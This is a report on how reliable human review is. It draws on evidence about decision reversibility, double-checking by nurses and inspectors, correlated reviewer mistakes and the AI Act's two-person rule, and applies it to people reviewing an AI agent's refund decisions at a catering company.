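A refund reviewer might take less care over a decision if they can change it later, for example by cancelling a refund before the afternoon payment run, or if they know a colleague will check it. Psychologists have mostly studied the first situation by letting people choose things to keep, and much of the evidence on the second comes from hospitals.

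### Changing one's own decision

Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, ran a photography course for Harvard students. Each student printed two of their own photographs, kept one and gave up the other. Some could swap the prints during the next few days, and the rest knew their choice was final. About three days later, the students with a final choice had grown fonder of the print they kept than the students who could still swap had. The effect was sizeable (a correlation of 0.45), but the comparison included only 25 students. Another 30 students predicted their feelings instead, and they expected that being able to swap would make no difference.

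Gilbert and Ebert acknowledged that students with a final choice may have chosen more carefully. That possibility matters most for reviewers, but Gilbert and Ebert designed their next experiment to rule it out. Students chose between two art posters and learned only afterwards whether they could exchange their choice within a month. Fifteen minutes later, the 14 students with a final choice ranked their poster an average of 0.71 places higher in a list of nine than they had before, while the 15 who could exchange theirs ranked it 0.07 places lower. Finality therefore made people happier with a choice they had already made, but whether it also makes them choose more carefully is still an open question.

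Researchers later looked for the cause. *Keeping one's options open* (2011), by Lottie Bullens, Frenk van Harreveld and Jens Förster, reports two experiments. In the first, ideas related to a decision came to mind more easily while people could still change it. In the second, people who had made a reversible decision felt more regret and had less available working memory (the capacity to hold and use information for a short time). The researchers suggest that this happens because people keep thinking about options that are still open.

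*Reversible decisions* (Bullens, van Harreveld and colleagues, 2013) reports three follow-up studies. In a Leiden Psychology Blog post, *Does the option to reverse a decision really make us happy?*, one of the researchers explains that people who can still change their minds dwell on the faults of what they chose and the merits of what they rejected, while people whose choice is final do the opposite.

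The effect on satisfaction has little independent support. *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility*, a review by Bullens and van Harreveld, calls the evidence for lower satisfaction unequivocal. Hafner, White and Handley, a separate team that had people choose drawing tools, write more cautiously in *Spoilt for choice* that the effect happens "sometimes". Nobody seems to have published an exact repeat of the photograph or poster experiment.

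At the request of the University of Amsterdam's board, *Evaluating the Scientific Veracity of PhD Theses* (Koopman, Oort and Klaassen, 2017) examined four theses that Förster had supervised. It found strong evidence of unreliable results in a paper from another student's thesis, which used data collected under Förster's responsibility. Bullens had collected all the data for her thesis, so that finding does not directly affect her studies. But the statistical tests did not suit her designs, so they could not confirm her results either.

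Even if all these findings are right, being satisfied with a consumer choice is different from reviewing a decision accurately. Students can hardly be wrong about which of their own photographs they prefer, but a reviewer can be wrong about whether the restaurant with the broken oven was owed a refund. A reviewer with lingering doubts about a decision might be more likely to notice a mistake in it.

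The research also gives conflicting hints about carefulness. If open decisions occupy working memory, a reviewer who can reopen any of the day's 120 cases might have less attention for the next one. But *How decision reversibility affects motivation* (2014), also by Bullens and colleagues, reports five studies in which reversible decisions tended to strengthen a *prevention focus*, a concern with avoiding losses and mistakes. Psychologists associate this focus with caution, so reviewers who can revise their decisions might work more carefully. One of the studies measured speed and accuracy, but only as signs of motivation, and none involved checking another person's or a machine's work.

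People may also rarely use the chance to change their minds. Only one student in the photography study asked for a swap, and Leiden Psychology Blog describes the same reluctance in people in general. So the catering company should not rely on reviewers to correct their own mistakes before the payment run. It could prompt them to look again when new information arrives.

### Knowing that somebody else will check

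Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. In an *independent* check, the second nurse works out the drug and dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a *primed* check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by reading out the dose and asking whether it looks right.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), a review by Alain Koyama and colleagues, found only 13 relevant studies, three of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no significant association, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the procedure. No study measured harm to patients.

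One of the good studies was a trial in which 43 pairs of nurses treated a simulated patient. Of the pairs assigned to double-check, 33 percent noticed a wrong dose that the researchers had introduced, compared with 9 percent of the other pairs. All of the double-checking pairs noticed a wrong drug, compared with 54 percent of the others. These differences are uncertain because the sample was small and the two groups handled different drugs. Independent checks caught each error more often than primed checks did.

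*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older trial that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 without. The trial's researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered to patients.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of them. Nurses made an independent check for 36 of these (1 percent) and a primed check for 3,296 (92.5 percent), and for the rest they made an incomplete check or none. Where the policy applied, double-checking had no significant association with errors. The odds of an error were 11 percent lower with double-checking, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 21 percent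 higher.

These numbers are evidence against primed checks. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether they work. Hospital managers who looked only at the signatures would have seen that nurses almost always complied.

Where the policy did not require a double-check, nurses chose to do one for 26 percent of doses, and the odds of an error were 29 percent lower for those doses. Perhaps a check works better when a nurse asks for it because something seems doubtful. But the nurses who asked may also have been more careful, or had more time. The catering company could try letting its reviewers request a second opinion. Doing this for 5 percent of the 10,000 monthly cases, at four minutes each, would take about 33 hours a month.

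Nurses have practical reasons for priming each other. The systematic review *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main obstacles to following the procedure. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, some nurses saw no need for a fresh check of a familiar drug. One said that the dose had been right on Wednesday and was still right. The researcher who observed them called the primed checks "performative at best". Refund reviewers who see the same kinds of claim every day could easily develop the same habit.

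The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US nonprofit, responded to the review by Koyama and colleagues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. ISMP agrees that good studies are scarce but still defends selective use of independent checks. Both positions are reasonable, because a lack of good evidence for a practice does not show that it fails. But that lack makes it hard to justify double-checking everything, especially when each check takes as long as it did in the children's hospital, an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

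A trial with food inspectors had more encouraging results. Daniel Ho's *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017) describes an experiment in which the health department for Seattle and King County randomly assigned half of its inspectors to more than four months of peer review. These inspectors visited establishments in pairs, recorded violations separately and then discussed their differences. Although both inspectors saw the same conditions, they disagreed 60 percent of the time.

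Ho then compared over 28,000 inspections that people from both groups carried out independently. Inspectors who had taken part in peer review recorded 17 to 19 percent more violations, and their results appeared to vary less between inspectors. They had probably learned from the discussions and from weekly training sessions. More recorded violations do not prove that the inspectors were more accurate, because they may only have lowered their threshold for citing a problem. The trial also did not test whether people rely on a later check, since no colleague would correct these inspections afterwards.

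An experiment by Dietlind Cymek, Anna Truckenbrodt and Linda Onnasch (2023) came closer to that question. They asked 42 people to search circuit boards for faults. Half worked alone, and half received boards that a robot had already inspected and marked. The robot was generally reliable but missed five faults. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, while people working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups took their time and looked at almost all of each board, so the people working after the robot apparently paid less attention. Records of viewing times and opened pages, like those the catering company keeps, would probably not have shown the difference.

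The people in that experiment came after an earlier check and relied on it. Researchers do not seem to have tested the opposite case, in which someone reviews an AI system's output knowing that a colleague will check the decision later. Tennis officials did not become less accurate on average once players could challenge their calls, but that is weak evidence about people who work through a long queue.

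### Why two checks can miss the same mistake

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 percent of bad refunds, and the company pays only if both approve. If their mistakes are independent, 1 percent of bad refunds (0.10 × 0.10) will get past both. Organisations often have something like this calculation in mind when they add a second reviewer.

But reviewers often make mistakes for the same reason. Suppose that in 58 of 1,000 bad refunds, the agent's summary leaves out the crucial fact, so both reviewers approve. Each reviewer also independently misses 42 of the remaining 942, so each misses 100 of the 1,000, or 10 percent, as before. They both miss the 58 and, by chance, about 2 more (42 × 42/942). The joint miss rate is 6 percent, six times what it would be if their mistakes were independent.

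If each reviewer misses a share *p* of bad cases and their misses have correlation *ρ*, both reviewers miss a share *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*) of bad cases. In the example, *p* is 0.10 and *ρ* is about 0.56, so both miss about 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06 of bad cases.

A third reviewer with the same summary would catch only about 2 of the remaining 60. Giving the second reviewer different information would help far more. If the second reviewer also had the delivery records and missed only 6 of the 58, the two would let through about 8 bad refunds in 1,000.

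Even people who work separately tend to fail on the same hard cases. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, students separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Across a million tests, several versions failed on the same test far more often than they would have if the failures had been independent.

Reviewers of AI agents can also share assumptions. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent's code was correct if it passed its automated tests. If the tests miss a fault, two programmers who assume this will both approve the faulty code.

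Gaube and colleagues recommend at least three layers of oversight. One person corrects individual outputs as they appear, another looks for patterns across many cases, and a third enforces legal and contractual duties. Because the people in each layer look at different things, they could be less likely to make the same mistake. In the catering company, someone who compared a month's refunds with that month's deliveries could discover what two reviewers had missed on the refund screen, though perhaps only after the refunds had been paid.

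A separate problem arises when reviewers rely on each other. Suppose the first reviewer becomes less careful because a second check is coming, and misses 25 percent of bad refunds instead of 10. If a careful second reviewer misses 10 percent of those, only 2.5 percent of bad refunds get through. But if the second reviewer sees the first approval, trusts it and misses half of those cases, 12.5 percent get through. The company would then be paying two reviewers to catch fewer bad refunds than one careful reviewer would.

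| Arrangement | First reviewer misses | Second reviewer misses, of those | Bad refunds that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| One careful reviewer | 10% | – | 10% |
| Two with independent mistakes | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Two with a shared cause | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| First relies on a careful second | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| First relies on the second, who trusts the first | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |

The middle figure, the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second reviewer also misses, is the important one. The company can estimate it by planting bad refunds and sending the second reviewer every one that the first approves. The second reviewer's overall accuracy would not be enough, because it includes many cases that the first reviewer would have caught.

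### The AI Act's two-person rule

From December 2027, Article 14(5) of the AI Act will prohibit organisations using remote biometric identification systems from acting on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The duty to log the verifiers' identities will apply from the same date. The two-person rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be.

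EU or national lawmakers can exempt systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum from the rule if they consider it disproportionate. These are among the uses where a false match can do the most harm. According to the Act's introductory text, the two verifiers may come from different organisations, and one may be the person operating the system.

The Act does not define "separately". Two officers could check a match at different times, with the second seeing that the first had confirmed it. This would arguably satisfy the wording, but the hospital evidence suggests that such primed checks add little. An organisation that wants a real second opinion should hide the first officer's decision from the second until both have decided.

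Even a blind check does not make the two people's mistakes independent. Both see the same pair of faces, which the software selected because they look alike, so a difficult pair may mislead both. David White and colleagues (2015) tested people on lists of possible matches from software that screened passport applications. Students made mistakes on more than half of the lists for adult faces, and passport officers who used the system at work did no better. Specially trained facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better, so the Act's requirement for competence and training may matter as much as the number of people checking.

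It would also help if one of the two looked at evidence other than the faces. In Angela Lipps's case, a second officer who compared the same photographs might well have agreed with the first, but her bank records showed that she had been in another state. Article 14(5) does not explicitly require either person to look for such evidence.

Requiring two confirmations also means rejecting more correct matches. If each verifier wrongly rejects 5 percent of them, and their mistakes are independent, at least one will reject 1 − 0.95² = 9.75 percent. That is probably acceptable when a false match could lead to the wrong person's arrest. It would be harder to accept in a search for a missing child, where an organisation might want to pass every disagreement to a specialist immediately.

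### Silent and announced checks

An organisation that adds a second check has to decide whether to tell the first reviewer. Reviewers who do not know about the check cannot rely on it, but keeping it secret gives up any benefit from accountability. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, since reviewers will notice when a colleague corrects their cases. In many countries, employers must tell staff how they are monitored.

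The company could tell reviewers that a colleague re-reviews a random sample of cases each month, without marking those cases on the screen. Each case would have only a 2 percent chance of being checked, so it would make no sense to approve a doubtful refund in the hope that a colleague would catch it.

The first reviewer may also rely on a colleague to catch mistakes if the colleague checks refunds before the company pays them. A check after payment can still expose a mistake but cannot prevent the loss, so the reviewer has less reason to rely on it. For most refunds, a random check after payment is probably enough. A few decisions, such as very large refunds or the release of a new version of the agent, need a second check beforehand, and the people involved will know about it. In those cases, the company could record both reviewers' answers separately and count the first reviewer's mistakes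 even when the second reviewer catches them.

The company could also measure whether its reviewers rely on a second check. It could plant bad refunds and randomly label half of them "a colleague will check this before payment", along with a similar share of ordinary cases so that the label did not reveal which refunds were planted. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in misses from 10 to 20 percent, it would need about 200 planted refunds in each group. If it planted 100 a month, the test would take four months.
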